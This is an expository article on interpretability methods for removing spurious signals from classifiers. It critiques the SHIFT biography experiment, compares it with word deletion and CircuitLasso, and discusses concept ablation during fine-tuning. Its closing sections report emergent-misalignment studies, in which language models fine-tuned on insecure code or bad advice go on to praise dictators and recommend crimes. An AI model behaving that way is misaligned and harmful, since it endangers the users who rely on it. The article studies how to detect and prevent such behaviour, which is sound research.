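Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, deliberately built small image datasets to imitate medicine, where data are scarce. Each dataset had 1,000 pictures, 200 of which were used for choosing settings. The smallest groups had two pictures each among those 200, so their measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. They concluded that this shortage made choosing between models unreliable.

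When there are many groups, it helps to choose a method's settings by the average accuracy of the few worst groups instead of the accuracy of the single worst. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) repainted photographs in up to 20 artistic styles, which let them create as many groups as they liked. They compared the two rules in tests with 64 groups. Averaging the three worst groups gave a higher final worst-group accuracy on five of six datasets, with a ten-point gain on birds. With only four groups, as in the biographies, an average of three is close to the ordinary average, so it is better to collect more biographies of male nurses.

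Training also adds noise. *GRIT* (2025) compares two training methods over ten repetitions and reports a difference of 1.3 points in worst-group accuracy, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.0. That interval doesn't include the uncertainty from using one particular test set. So an ablation that appears to raise worst-group accuracy by a point or two could have no real effect.

The minimum accuracy across groups covers only the groups that someone defined. Suppose 10% of the male nurses in a test set work in schools, and the classifier gets 4% of them right, compared with 94% of the others. The accuracy for male nurses is 85%, and the table doesn't show that the classifier fails on most of those who work in schools.

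*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this kind of failure by changing the mix of bird species inside the smallest group of Waterbirds while keeping the group's definition the same. The worst-group accuracy of most existing methods fell noticeably. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) proposes a method that searches for groups automatically, but its main measure of success is still the lowest accuracy over predefined groups.

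The lowest group accuracy is a better figure to report than the gap between groups, because the gap also shrinks when accuracy falls in the better-served group. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) examined eight bias-reduction methods on 32 tasks with tabular data. Larger gains in fairness tended to come with larger decreases in the share of people the models selected and in the share of suitable people they found. There are only four group accuracies here, so it makes sense to print them all.

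### Do the benchmarks agree?

Worst-group accuracy doesn't seem to measure a general ability to ignore spurious signals, because methods that do well on one dataset often don't do well on others. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results and found that scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA and negatively correlated with those on NICO++, another image dataset. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++.

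They propose that a valid benchmark should meet three conditions. Ordinary training should produce clearly different accuracies across groups. Different methods should get different scores. And the benchmark should rank methods in much the same way as other benchmarks whose difficulty has the same source. To measure how much of a task's difficulty is due to the spurious signal, Bell and colleagues compare two models on the worst test group:

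$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{right answers} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{right answers} \mid \text{ordinary model})}.$$

The reweighted model is trained with extra weight on rare groups, which discourages it from using the spurious signal. A large $K$ means the reweighting made the correct answers in the worst group much more probable. If $K$ is near zero, the reweighting made little difference, so the group must be difficult for some other reason.

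As expected, the measure rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and fell when they blurred the backgrounds with noise. It was 1.32 for both the original Waterbirds and a copy with city and countryside backgrounds, and 2.39 for CelebA.

ImageNetBG, a benchmark of objects on different backgrounds, failed all three conditions. Under ordinary training, the standard deviation of its group accuracies was 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 for Waterbirds, so no group did much worse than the others. MultiNLI, a text dataset that Sagawa and colleagues had used, produced differences between groups and methods, but its results didn't agree more with those of similar benchmarks than with those of dissimilar ones.

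Bell and colleagues recommend finding the benchmark whose $K$ is closest to that of your own data and using the method that did best on it. This choice was best or tied for best on five of the eight datasets they tried, though often by only about a point. On one dataset, it was nearly eight points worse than choosing by the average over valid benchmarks. I think the paper's diagnosis is more useful than this remedy.

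In later experiments by Mussard and colleagues, the ranking of methods also varied, depending on the number of groups. Group DRO was the best method on two datasets with few groups, but a simple method that balances the group sizes did better with 64 groups. With 144 groups, no method that worked without group information was significantly better than ordinary training. Benchmarks also disagree outside research on spurious correlations. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 general AI benchmarks and found that those meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently.

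The same method can get different scores on the same dataset. For group DRO on CivilComments, a set of online comments, Bell and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 72.5%, while *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 69.0%. Comparing a classifier's accuracy before and after an ablation on the same examples is therefore safer than comparing it with a figure from another paper. A good result on nurses and professors is also weak evidence about any other pair of signals.

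### Changing the gender in one biography

A balanced set compares different people. Male nurses may work in different specialties from female nurses or write about themselves differently, and either could lower accuracy on their biographies even if the classifier ignored gender. A counterfactual pair avoids this by comparing two versions of the same biography that differ only in the person's gender.

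The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the two versions get different predictions:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_j) \neq f(x'_j)\right].$$

In the invented classifier with both signals, changing the gender flips 84% of predictions. Removing the "woman" feature halves this to 42%, and removing both gender features brings it to zero. Worst-group accuracy did not change after the first removal. The flip rate also needs no profession labels, so it doesn't measure whether predictions are correct. It has to be reported with an accuracy figure, because a classifier that always answers "professor" never flips.

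Pairs are more informative when the experimenter ablates the feature in both versions. The biography from the earlier example scored 1.4 with the "née" feature and 0.2 without it. Suppose the feature is inactive in the male version, which scores −0.3.

| | Feature intact | Feature ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Female version | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Male version | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Difference due to gender | 1.7 | 0.5 |

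The ablation removes 1.2 of the 1.7 points by which gender changes the score, and the remaining 0.5 must come from elsewhere. If the feature were about family life instead, for example, it might be equally active in both versions. Ablating it would then lower both scores by the same amount and leave the difference at 1.7. The feature would have a large effect on the output without carrying the gender information its label describes.

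*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known measurement of this kind for text. Paid workers rewrote restaurant reviews from a set of 2,299 so that one aspect changed, for example from good food to bad food, and everything else stayed the same. The originals and edits together made 15,089 texts. Five people judged each aspect of every text, and in 99% of the edits the majority verdict matched the intended change.

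A concept's effect on a model is the average difference between the model's outputs for the two versions in each pair. Changing the food from bad to good raised human readers' ratings by 1.84 stars on average and a BERT model's predicted ratings by 1.90. For service, the human figure was 0.98 and the model's was 1.42, so service affected the model's ratings more than people's. In the biography task, the correct effect of gender is known in advance to be zero, because changing the pronouns in a nurse's biography does not change the person's occupation.

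Abraham and colleagues used the pairs to test methods that predict a concept's effect without seeing the edited text. None of them beat a simple baseline that found another review with the desired combination of aspects and took the difference in the model's outputs. This result is a reason to measure effects on real pairs where possible.

To write good pairs, the rewriters often had to change much of the text, which suggests that swapping a few words wouldn't have been enough. A program that only replaces "she" with "he" leaves "née", a women's college and a first name in place. The classifier can still infer the original gender from these clues, so the flip rate comes out too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues' experiment with deleted names and pronouns showed how much gender information such edits can leave behind.

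Swapping gendered words can also change more than the gender. "Her" sometimes has to become "his" and sometimes "him", so a program that always uses the same replacement produces ungrammatical sentences. Turning a woman who chairs a society for women in science into a man makes the text odd, and the classifier may react to that instead of the gender. As a precaution, researchers can rewrite some biographies without changing the gender and measure how often the predictions flip. Language models can now rewrite the text more fluently than a list of word pairs can, but a person still has to check that the gender changed completely and the career didn't.

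### Can gender still be read from the output?

Marks and colleagues also report how accurately each classifier predicts gender on the balanced set, counting "nurse" as a guess of "woman" and "professor" as a guess of "man". Half of the people in each profession are women, so a classifier that ignores gender should score 50%.

This figure follows from the group accuracies. Let $a$ be the average accuracy on female nurses and male professors, and $c$ the average on female professors and male nurses. In the first two groups, a correct answer about profession is also a correct guess of gender. In the other two, a correct answer is a wrong guess. The accuracy for gender is therefore

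$$\frac{a + (1 - c)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - c}{2}.$$

For the invented classifier, it is 92% at first, 71% without the "woman" feature and 50% without either gender feature. It changes after the first removal, as does the flip rate, but worst-group accuracy does not.

An accuracy of 50% for gender can mislead in two ways. First, a classifier that has lost all its information and guesses also gets 50%, so the profession accuracy should be reported too. Second, differences between groups can cancel. If a classifier is right about 90% of women and 60% of men in both professions, $a$ and $c$ are both 75%, and the accuracy for gender is exactly 50%. Its output doesn't reveal anyone's gender, but it is much less accurate for men, as the worst-group accuracy of 60% shows.

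### Choosing features and checking the choice

All these tests need information about the spurious property. Someone has to record each person's gender to compute group accuracies, or know which words to rewrite to create pairs. Delzer and Bender point out that labelling by hand is often infeasible, and the automatic method they tried had trouble with complex properties and very small groups.

A check can require only a modest amount of data. At an accuracy of 80%, about 180 biographies in a group give a standard error of 3 points. But if only 1% of the available biographies are of male nurses, someone has to go through about 18,000 to find 180. People also can't label a property they don't suspect. This is part of the appeal of SHIFT, since someone reading its list of features may come across an unexpected one.

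A developer can use data with gender labels either to select features or to validate a selection. Selection can be done, for instance, by ablating each feature and removing those that most affect the accuracy for gender, as the feature skyline of Marks and colleagues does on the balanced set. Or the developer can choose features by the features' own labels alone, as in SHIFT, and use the balanced set only to check the choice. This second method tests the developer's judgment, while the first mainly shows what was possible with more information.

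A method can use group labels without training on them, and published comparisons don't always make this obvious. Just Train Twice trains one model, then a second with extra weight on the first model's mistakes, and neither step uses group labels. But researchers usually choose its settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. *SAGE* (2026) lists Just Train Twice's worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 81.1% when the validation data have group labels and 40.6% when they don't.

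A developer shouldn't use the same examples to choose which feature to ablate and to measure the resulting gain in accuracy. Suppose they try ablating 100 features, none of which makes a real difference, and chance typically moves the measured worst-group accuracy by about 3 points either way. The best of the 100 will appear to raise it by around 7.5 points, but its expected gain on new biographies is zero. This bias is larger for small groups, because chance moves their accuracy more.

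The balanced set also becomes selection data if a reader judges the features, sees the group accuracies, changes a few judgments and tests again. The final accuracy figure should then come from biographies that were not used in the revisions.

Both texts in a counterfactual pair also have to be in the same split. Abraham and colleagues kept each review together with all its rewritten versions, so that no model was tested on a variant of a text it was trained on. For the biographies, it would make sense to keep all pages about the same person together as well.

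## Did human judgments hold up on the biography classifier?

Marks and colleagues chose which features to remove by reading their labels. After they ablated those features and retrained the classification head, the classifier distinguished nurses from professors on the balanced set almost as accurately as one trained on that set. The judgments held up in that sense, but it is harder to say how much they contributed, because most of the features they reviewed were about gender and because deleting a few gendered words from the biographies gives about the same accuracy.

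### The experiment

They built one classifier on Pythia-70M and another on Gemma-2-2B, and trained both heads on the ambiguous set. For Pythia, they picked the layer with the best accuracy on held-out ambiguous biographies. Many of Gemma's layers did equally well on that test, so for this one choice they used the balanced set. They picked layer 22, where the head generalised worst, to leave as much room for improvement as possible. Gemma's starting accuracy is therefore probably lower than a developer would normally see.

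Next they looked for the features that mattered. The output they measured was the classifier's loss on the ambiguous set,

$$m(x) = -\log P(\text{right answer} \mid x).$$

For each feature, they used the average of ten gradients to estimate how much zeroing it would change the loss, and kept the features whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold. Of the more than half a million features that feed into the Pythia head, they kept 67, and on Gemma they kept 46. Researchers call a set of influential components like this a circuit.

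They then read about each feature on Neuronpedia and decided whether it was relevant to the task. They judged 55 of the 67 Pythia features and 43 of the 46 Gemma features irrelevant. Many of the Pythia features detected gendered pronouns or names. Only a few carried information about profession, such as one for nursing words and one for passages about science and academia.

They then zeroed all the features they had judged irrelevant. As an optional last step, they retrained the head on activations from the ablated model, again using the ambiguous set. They did not change the language model's weights. Retraining was a risk because every woman in the ambiguous set is a nurse, so the new head could have learned to use gender again from any trace the ablation had missed.

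The table gives percentages on the balanced set. In the gender columns, 50 is the ideal.

| | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
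| SHIFT, head retrained | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

The oracle is a head trained on the balanced set with its profession labels. On Pythia, SHIFT with retraining closes 96% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between the original classifier and the oracle, and on Gemma it closes nearly all of it. Gender accuracy stays within 2.4 points of 50%, so the new heads did not go back to using gender.

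Without retraining, the Gemma result is much less impressive. The classifier's answers hardly depend on gender any more, yet its worst group is at 50.0%. The formula for gender accuracy from the previous section helps to explain this. Run backwards, it gives the average accuracy $a$ on female nurses and male professors, and the average $c$ on female professors and male nurses:

$$a = 76.0 + 51.5 - 50 = 77.5, \qquad c = 76.0 - 51.5 + 50 = 74.5.$$

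No group's accuracy can exceed 100%, so the group at 50.0% must belong to the second pair, with the other group in that pair at 99.0%. The classifier is therefore right about half the time on either male nurses or female professors and almost always right on the other group. Most likely the ablation shifted every biography's score towards one profession, as in the earlier punctuation-feature example. Retraining can easily repair this shift by moving the head's cut-off, which would explain why accuracy jumped to 95.0%.

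### Was the human choice near-optimal?

Marks and colleagues compared SHIFT without retraining to the feature skyline, which selects features by measured effect instead of by label. The skyline uses the 55 features in the same circuit (43 on Gemma) that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy for gender on the balanced set. From this comparison, they concluded that SHIFT "optimally or near-optimally identifies the best features to remove".

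The two methods could not have chosen very different features. Two sets of 55 features from a circuit of 67 must have some in common, and the same goes for two sets of 43 from a circuit of 46:

$$55 + 55 - 67 = 43, \qquad 43 + 43 - 46 = 40.$$

The human choice and the skyline differ in at most 12 features on Pythia and at most 3 on Gemma. Any other choice of the same size would also have shared most of its features with the skyline, so similar accuracy is only weak evidence of good human judgment.

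The accuracies also differ in the worst group, where the human choice is 13.1 points better than the skyline on Pythia and 6.7 points worse on Gemma. At most three swapped features produced the whole difference on Gemma, so a single mistaken judgment can lower worst-group accuracy substantially, at least before retraining.

A person could do better than the skyline, which ranks features by their individual effect on gender accuracy and so need not give the highest possible worst-group accuracy. Comparing the human choice with the skyline therefore doesn't show how close that choice is to optimal. The human choice even reduced gender accuracy slightly more than the skyline did, to 54.0% against 54.3% on Pythia and 51.5% against 53.7% on Gemma. To find out whether a choice is near-optimal, you would have to compare it with many others. There are only 15,180 ways to keep three of Gemma's 46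 features, and testing a few hundred at random would give a good idea of how the human choice ranks.

The skyline's figures for Pythia are also inconsistent if the four groups are the same size, as they are supposed to be. In that case $c$, the average accuracy of one pair of groups, is 88.5 − 54.3 + 50 = 84.2%. If one group in that pair were at 62.9%, the other would have to be at 105.5%. The other pair averages 92.8%, so a group at 62.9% there would require an even higher figure. If the profession and gender figures are right, no group can be below 68.4%, and the human choice leads by at most 7.6 points instead of 13.1. Perhaps the groups weren't quite equal in practice, or one of the figures comes from a different run.

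The table also has no retrained version of the skyline. On Gemma, retraining raised SHIFT's worst-group accuracy by 42.9 points, so the skyline's 6.7-point lead could easily disappear or grow if both heads were retrained. The evidence suggests that choosing features by the researchers' labels worked about as well as ranking them by measured effect, without needing gender labels, but "near-optimal" is too strong a description.

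The neuron skyline applies the same criterion to neurons, the single entries of an activation list, and replaces the chosen ones with their average values. It does far worse, and on Gemma it lowers worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to 5.6%. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most involved in predicting gender are also useful for predicting profession. They had also planned to have a person judge neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. The SAE therefore mattered here because it gave people units they could interpret and separated gender from profession well enough that removing the gender signal left the profession signal mostly intact.

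### Which controls are missing?

Ablating random features changed almost nothing, which rules out the idea that removing any 55 features would have helped, but this is an easy test to pass. Marks and colleagues describe the control only as the same number of "randomly selected SAE features", and they don't state in the main text or the appendices which features they chose from.

If they chose the 55 random features from all the SAEs that feed into the Pythia head, the null result was close to guaranteed. Each of these 16 SAEs has 32,768 features, about 97 of which are active on an average token. An average of 55 × 97 / 32,768 ≈ 0.16 of the random features would therefore be active on each token, so at least five in six tokens would pass through the model untouched. The control would be more demanding if they chose only from features active on biographies.

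Even then, it would not separate the two steps of SHIFT, which are finding the features with large effects and reading their labels. To measure what reading the labels adds, an experimenter could ablate 55 of the circuit's 67 features at random. On average, this would remove 45 of the 55 features that the researchers judged irrelevant and 10 of the 12 that they wanted to keep. On Gemma, ablating 43 of the 46 features at random would remove about 40 of the 43 judged irrelevant, and four times out of five it would also remove all three that the researchers kept.

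If these random choices gave nearly the same worst-group accuracy as SHIFT, then SHIFT's accuracy came mostly from finding the circuit, and the labels added little. If they did much worse, the researchers must have needed the labels to identify the few features to spare. The control should also include a version with retraining. A retrained head can learn to predict profession from the many features outside the circuit and from the SAEs' error terms, so its accuracy might recover even if the ablation removed every nursing feature in the circuit.

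A still simpler control would be to ablate the whole circuit. This amounts to calling every feature irrelevant without reading any labels, which would match the researchers' judgments on 82% of the Pythia features and 93% of the Gemma features. Their judgments could improve on this control only through the 12 Pythia features and 3 Gemma features they did not call irrelevant.

### How hard were the judgments?

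Four things made the task easier than it might be elsewhere.

The features in the biography task were unusually easy to interpret. In a separate test, Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to rate the interpretability of Pythia features from 0 to 100. Random SAE features averaged 52.8, while the 30 features with the largest effects in the biography task averaged 81.5. Pronoun features are among the easiest to recognise, so a method that does well on them might do worse on features that people find hard to name.

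The researchers saw both the texts that activated each feature and the output words it promoted, so the experiment can't show how well someone would have judged the features from the texts alone. The promoted words are evidence about what a feature does inside the language model, though they concern next-word prediction rather than the nurse classifier.

The SHIFT researchers made the judgments themselves, and they had built the ambiguous set so that gender would be the spurious signal. Their paper presents SHIFT as usable when nobody knows the unintended signals in advance. That may well be true, since a long list of pronoun features would be hard to overlook. But the experiment didn't test it, because the people judging the features already knew which signal was spurious.

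On Gemma, Marks and colleagues could not interpret some features that are active mainly on the special token marking the beginning of a text. These features can have large effects on the model's output, but the words they promote are generally uninformative. The researchers neither judged nor ablated them, and also left them out of the feature skyline. This was reasonable for the comparison, but a developer who applied SHIFT to a new classifier would have to decide what to do with an influential feature that nobody can label, and the Gemma results don't measure how well people make that decision.

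### Is it enough to delete the pronouns?

A 2025 forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, raises a more basic doubt about the experiment by suggesting that a developer may not need features at all on this dataset.

Ten of the 55 features ablated in Pythia come from an SAE placed directly after the embedding layer. At that point the model has only looked up a fixed list of numbers for each token and has not yet used the surrounding text, so a feature there can depend only on the token itself. Ablating an embedding feature for "she" is therefore close to deleting the word from the text.

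The post compares ablating only these ten features with ablating only the other 45. It follows up a similar result in an appendix by Karvonen and colleagues. The first and last rows below are the original SHIFT figures.

| Features ablated in Pythia-70M | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| The 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| The 45 other features | 84% | 58.5% |
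| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |

After the ten embedding features are ablated, ablating the other 45 features judged spurious adds only 3.7 points to worst-group accuracy. Separately, the two partial ablations raise average accuracy by 23.7 and about 22 points, but together they raise it by only 26.6. One would expect this large overlap if later features pass on what the embedding features detect, because ablating either set would then interrupt much of the same path to the head.

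If ten judgments about single words account for most of the good result, then the result mainly shows that people can recognise a feature for "she" or "Mrs". It tells us much less about the other 45 judgments, several of which could have been wrong without much effect on the final figure.

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* then tests a method without SAEs, which deletes the pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles from the ambiguous biographies and trains a linear probe on the remaining text. At layer 1 of Pythia-70M, this probe reached 93.7% accuracy on average and 89.2% in the worst group, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for SHIFT with retraining.

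It is surprising that such a short list of words is enough. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted more words and still found gaps between men and women, but they studied 28 occupations, some of them closely related. Nursing and academic work have very different vocabularies. Once the pronouns are gone, words like "hospital" and "university" are probably stronger clues to occupation than any remaining trace of gender, so gender would improve the probe's predictions less, even if the probe could still detect it.

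Word deletion matches SHIFT at layer 1, its best layer, but falls behind at layer 4, which Marks and colleagues chose for SHIFT's classifier. A probe trained at layer 4 after the same deletions reached only 86.5%, which is 6.6 points below SHIFT with retraining and 2 points below SHIFT without it. By that layer, gender information from the first name may have spread to other tokens. A developer who has only the ambiguous set may not be able to tell that layer 1 is the better choice, since a probe that uses gender can score perfectly on that set.

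The post also trains a probe on the embeddings of another language model, so the probe never sees anything that the model computes from context. This probe reached 92.7% with the gendered words deleted, while the oracle probe, trained on the original text of a balanced set, reached 89%. Deleting words can't really be better than training on balanced data, and the post notes that the result holds for one random seed. The reversal suggests that differences of three or four points between methods on this task may not mean much.

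The post's conclusion is only that nurses and professors are too easy a test for SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. A method that could detect only individual words would also have passed.

### The reply

Marks, the first author of the SHIFT paper, accepted the post's main criticism in the first comment under it. He agreed that a developer with the same information that SHIFT uses can match its result on this task. He separated two things that such an experiment could establish.

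First, SHIFT worked as intended. Ablating the features removed enough gender information that the retrained head did not learn the same rule as before. This was not guaranteed, because an SAE can leave much of an activation vector in its error term. The word-deletion result doesn't affect this finding.

The second is whether the method does better than simpler ones, and Marks agreed that the post had refuted the claim that it does. He also considered the defence that word deletion will clearly fail on some other tasks, whereas there is no reason to expect SHIFT to fail on them. He doubted the second part, because SHIFT may have worked here only by effectively deleting gendered words, in which case it would fail wherever word deletion fails. He thought only further experiments could settle the matter.

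He did see very weak evidence for SHIFT in the results that don't rely on embedding features. On Pythia, ablating the other 45 features still raised worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 58.5%. On Gemma, Marks and colleagues used no SAE on the embeddings, and SHIFT with retraining still reached 92.9%. "Very weak" seems about right, because a feature in one of Gemma's early layers can still simply detect the word "she". The absence of an embedding SAE therefore doesn't show that the judgments concerned anything more abstract than words.

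Marks noted, as a minor point, that SHIFT can reveal a spurious correlation nobody had noticed, while word deletion requires the developer to know about it already. In a later comment, he put less weight on this advantage, saying he wasn't sure that interpretability is useful for discovering spurious correlations. The biography result impressed him because a person who already knows about the correlation can remove it without labelled data that isolates gender. He added that the success of word deletion made him less confident that SHIFT will work on harder tasks, but he thought it did not weaken the conceptual argument.

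Word deletion doesn't need such data either, so both methods share this advantage on the biographies. The argument for SHIFT depends on signals that no word list can capture. For example, someone might want to stop a classifier from rewarding answers that merely look good to the person grading them, and deleting a set of words would not do that. The biography experiment was too easy to show whether people can correctly pick out the features for such a signal.

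Marks knew of only one other kind of technique that works under the same conditions, and the SHIFT paper tests a version of it called concept bottleneck probing. The developer writes down 20 words related to the intended signal, such as "nurse", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation". For each biography, the method measures how similar the model's averaged activations are to its activations for each word, and the head receives only these 20 similarities as input. Worst-group accuracy was 67.7% on Pythia and 86.7% on Gemma. This is clearly worse than SHIFT with retraining, but on Gemma it is far better than SHIFT without retraining. The method also needs a different kind of judgment, since the developer has to decide what the classifier should use but doesn't have to examine what it uses now.

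### CircuitLasso

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the biography experiment with a cheaper way of finding the features for a person to read. Their method, CircuitLasso, averages the strengths of one layer's SAE features over each biography to give a vector $z$. It then predicts the profession $y$ directly from those averages:

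$$\hat{A} = \arg\min_A \; \mathcal{L}(y, A^{\top} z) + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the prediction loss. The second penalises the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them towards zero. A person then reads the features with the largest coefficients, picks out those related to gender, and sets them to zero.

Guo and colleagues' objection to regressions on recorded activations doesn't apply here, because the regression is itself the classifier. In SHIFT, gender information can still reach the head through the SAE's error term. CircuitLasso avoids this problem because its classifier receives only the features.

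Yin and colleagues also check their labels in a way that the SHIFT researchers did not describe. After collecting the words that most strongly activate a feature, they edit one of those words in a single text and see whether the activation changes. For example, in an experiment on a different dataset, a feature they had labelled "-self" had an activation of 1.35 on "himself" in one sentence, which fell to zero when they replaced the word with "him". This check takes a few seconds and can expose a label that fits the top examples only by coincidence.

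They ran both methods on Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B. Each cell gives average accuracy for profession, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 / 24.4 | 69.6 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 23.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 / 67.7 | 90.1 / 86.8 | 94.7 / 91.5 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 / 76.0 | 72.8 / 43.7 | 77.1 / 67.9 |
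| SHIFT, head retrained | 93.1 / 89.0 | 94.2 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 / 75.8 | 77.5 / 50.5 | 81.5 / 69.8 |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 94.2 / 88.7 | 95.1 / 92.9 | 96.9 / 91.5 |
| Oracle | 93.0 / 91.4 | 95.1 / 91.7 | 95.7 / 90.5 |

The Gemma-2-2B column reports a repeat of the original experiment. Accuracies before retraining differ a lot between the two papers. The original classifier's worst-group accuracy is 4.1% here and was 18.2% in the first run, and SHIFT reaches 43.7% instead of 50.0%. After retraining, the two runs agree to within a point, at 92.4% and 92.9%, so the retrained figure is evidently the one to rely on. The variation before retraining also weakens any conclusion from the comparison between the human choice and the feature skyline, which was made entirely before retraining.

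The Pythia column adds less because its figures for the original classifier, concept bottleneck probing and SHIFT match the 2025 paper to the last digit. It is safer to treat them as the old results than as a replication. However, Yin and colleagues don't explain why they list 49 selected features for SHIFT on Pythia when Marks and colleagues had ablated 55 of 67.

With retraining, CircuitLasso's worst-group accuracy is within 1.2 points of SHIFT's on all three models. Yin and colleagues claim only that their method is faster, not that it is more accurate. CircuitLasso found the features in 36.5 seconds on Pythia, compared with 257.6 for SHIFT, and in 107.4 seconds on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 908.4. These times don't include the human reading. If a person spends two minutes on each of the 59 features selected on Gemma-2-9B, the reading takes about two hours, so saving 13 minutes of computation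 makes little difference. The saving would matter more if a language model did the reading.

It is hard to tell how much removing gender features contributed to CircuitLasso's accuracy, because the table has no row for its classifier with all the features intact. A classifier built on SAE features may depend on gender more or less than one built on raw activations. The gender figures also need care. Yin and colleagues report 50.1% for CircuitLasso on Pythia before retraining, and say the column measures how well gender can be predicted from the classifier's representation. If they had measured it from the classifier's answers, as the SHIFT paper does, then with equal groups, the 90.5% average and 75.8% worst-group accuracy would again imply an impossible 105% accuracy for some group.

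On Gemma-2-9B, the methods score almost the same on this task. Twenty keywords and CircuitLasso with retraining both reach a worst-group accuracy of 91.5%, slightly above the oracle. Neither the keywords nor the oracle requires a person to judge features. Yin and colleagues did not compare against word deletion, so it is unknown whether reading features works any better than deleting pronouns on the larger models.

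## Do such judgments hold up on other tasks and on images?

The biography experiments did not compare removing what someone judged undesirable with removing something else of similar size and influence. None of the following experiments fully makes this comparison, but some come closer than the random control for SHIFT did.

### Removing directions during fine-tuning

SHIFT removes features from a finished classifier. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, remove directions while a model is still learning. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. A person first decides which directions in the activations stand for concepts that the model should not learn to use. Let the columns of $V$ be those directions, at right angles to each other and of length one. During training,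 the code replaces each activation vector $h$ with

$$h' = h - V V^{\top} h.$$

Later layers then receive nothing along these directions, so training can't lower the loss by strengthening them at that point.

One of Casademunt and colleagues' three tasks was emergent misalignment, which Betley, Tan and colleagues described in *Emergent misalignment* (2025). After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The training examples resemble the ambiguous set of biographies, because "write insecure code" and "be a malicious assistant" fit them equally well. The two can be distinguished only by asking the model unrelated questions. Casademunt and colleagues report that their method made misaligned answers about ten times rarer without lowering performance on the training task.

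Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried the same operation on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open language model, and included a random control. He ran the model on identical responses twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. He then extracted a few directions from the differences in activations instead of choosing directions by reading labels, so the name "persona" comes from how he built them. He fixed the directions before any fine-tuning on bad advice.

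Without an intervention, 27.7% of the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Projecting out the persona directions throughout fine-tuning reduced this to 0.0%, while projecting out the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Like the random features in the biography experiment, this is a weak control, because a few random directions out of 5,120 capture little of the model's computation. Nadaf acknowledges that he ran no control with directions that the model uses as heavily as the persona directions. Because the persona directions overlap with a known "assistant" direction, he also checked whether he had merely damaged the model's general behaviour as an assistant. After he removed that overlap, the rate was still 0.0%.

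The projection also stopped the model from learning its training task. The share of answers that gave the bad advice it was trained to give fell from 90.2% to zero. This measure comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that raises the ratings of all the answers will lower it. Still, the intervention failed for a developer who wants to keep the narrow behaviour and remove the broad one.

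*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a method meant to avoid such losses. It finds a direction from the weight changes made by fine-tuning, without anyone labelling it, and filters the weight updates while leaving the concept available in the activations. When Nadaf filtered the weight updates using his own persona directions, misalignment barely changed, from 26.7% to 26.6%. The unsupervised method chooses its directions differently, so his result doesn't test it.

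### When the right name leads to the wrong removal

Two results suggest caution about removing a direction based on its label. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) extracted misalignment directions from models fine-tuned on different data, using differences between average activations. Ablating a medical-advice model's own misalignment direction reduced its misalignment, but ablating the misalignment direction extracted from a model trained on insecure code significantly increased it. Earlier work had found that such directions were very similar across models, and Nadaf also found close agreement among three models. But his three models had all been trained on bad advice, so their agreement doesn't show that the same direction will work for models trained on code.

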